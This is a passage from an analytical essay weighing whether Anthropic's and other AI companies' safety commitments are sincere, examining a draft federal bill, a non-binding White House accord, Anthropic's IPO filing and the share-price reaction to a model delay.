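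According to the same post, it is telling that Anthropic's warnings keep coming shortly before or after a launch or fundraising event. That could easily be a coincidence. If a company launches, files or raises something every three weeks, every date falls within 11 days of such an event.

The most damaging evidence against Anthropic is a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model threatened imminent damage of more than $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. After criticism, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the wording on state law.

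Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did none of the things Amodei's November essay recommends. He has promised to think better of the company if it backs a strong bill. Anthropic says federal law should be a floor, and the draft shows a gap between its private lobbying and its public statements that should make us discount the statements. A six-week delay doesn't close that gap, because Anthropic can end a delay whenever it likes but would have to obey a law.

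### An accord without legal force

Companies have also accepted limits as a group. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Amodei welcomed the accord as similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators.

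The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Congress didn't pass it, no agency issued it as a regulation, and it sets no penalty. A president can direct federal agencies, but he can't create new duties for private companies by signing a document with them. If one of the six companies never hired an auditor, no court could order it to.

The accord could have some indirect effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might therefore face a case. But these laws apply only to deception, so they wouldn't stop a company from openly abandoning the accord.

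Signing is almost no evidence of sincerity, because it required so little that all six signed, including Meta, whose chief executive saw no need for a common slowdown. OpenAI promised similarly little in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and called for capability thresholds without giving a number for any of them.

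### What the share price can't tell us

Some critics think Anthropic's caution was meant for investors. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the shares jumped, which might suggest investors saw the delay as good for profits.

Reports of the jump in Anthropic's share price range from about 7 per cent to almost 16. The correct figure for the day is 15.9 per cent, from $91.88 at Friday's close to $106.45 on Monday. The lower figures come from earlier that day. Tech Trenches gives the morning's rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) calls $102.32 the closing price, but it appeared at 1:27 p.m. in New York, more than two and a half hours before trading ended. It also counts about 145 million shares traded, against 376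 million by the end of the day. EconoTimes reported the full rise that evening in *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

The share price was already volatile before the essay. Investors who bought in the offering paid $83, and the shares opened at $111.50. Three trading days later they closed below the offer price at $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, and they touched $73.85 that week. On the Friday before the essay, they gained about 11 per cent. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, calls the essay the trigger for the rise that followed it, but concedes that nobody can prove the connection.

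Other news on 30 November could also have moved the price. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to indexes that many funds copy, so those funds had to buy the shares. An analyst predicted faster revenue growth, and the Nasdaq rose by 1.45 per cent. Investors already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed it to them in October. Even if the essay did move the price, investors might have been pleased by the prospect of a rule that burdens competitors, a lower risk of disaster, or a confident chief executive.

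The listing explains Anthropic's publicity better than it explains the model's delay. A company about to sell shares has a reason to appear both responsible and unstoppable, and thezvi thinks the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Disclosing a postponed model and possible lost revenue worked against that aim. The offering also didn't let outside investors forbid such delays. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the company has a legal duty to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' financial interests.

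### Which costs count, and as evidence of what

Each of the other commercial explanations fits some cases better than others. Customers' demand for reliability explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can't explain a delay to pretraining, which customers don't see.

Liability has the widest reach. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe could cause damage too large to insure. A company that can't insure against such damage has good reason to stop and repair its systems after a near miss.

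Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. If so, a careful company's reputation can still suffer from a careless rival's mistake, which gives the company more reason to want everyone to slow down than to slow down alone.

A prospectus warning that models could harm humanity is weaker evidence than a statement that the company postponed a model. The State of AI argues, correctly, that Anthropic could once talk about existential risk with few consequences, whereas in a prospectus it does so under legal liability. But companies that list too many risks rarely get into trouble, while those that leave one out may be sued. The finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long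 lists are common.

Fear of liability is a selfish motive, but a company feels it only if it thinks its models might do harm. OpenAI's two pauses are therefore modest evidence that its leaders believed their agents were dangerous, even if they cared only about lawsuits. Anthropic held back Mythos for months, which is stronger evidence of the same kind because the delay was longer and easier to see. These cases count against Sacks's claim that the companies exaggerate the danger, but not against his claim that they want rules that suit them.

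Only the Pentagon dispute shows a company accepting a large and open-ended loss that outsiders could confirm. It is credible evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money and political favour to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It doesn't show that they would slow AI development, because they dropped their promise to pause in the same week. The pretraining delay would be the best evidence of that if Anthropic could prove it. For now, the delay suggests that the company values the security of its weights at several hundred million dollars or more, as a developer might whether it was public-spirited or merely prudent.
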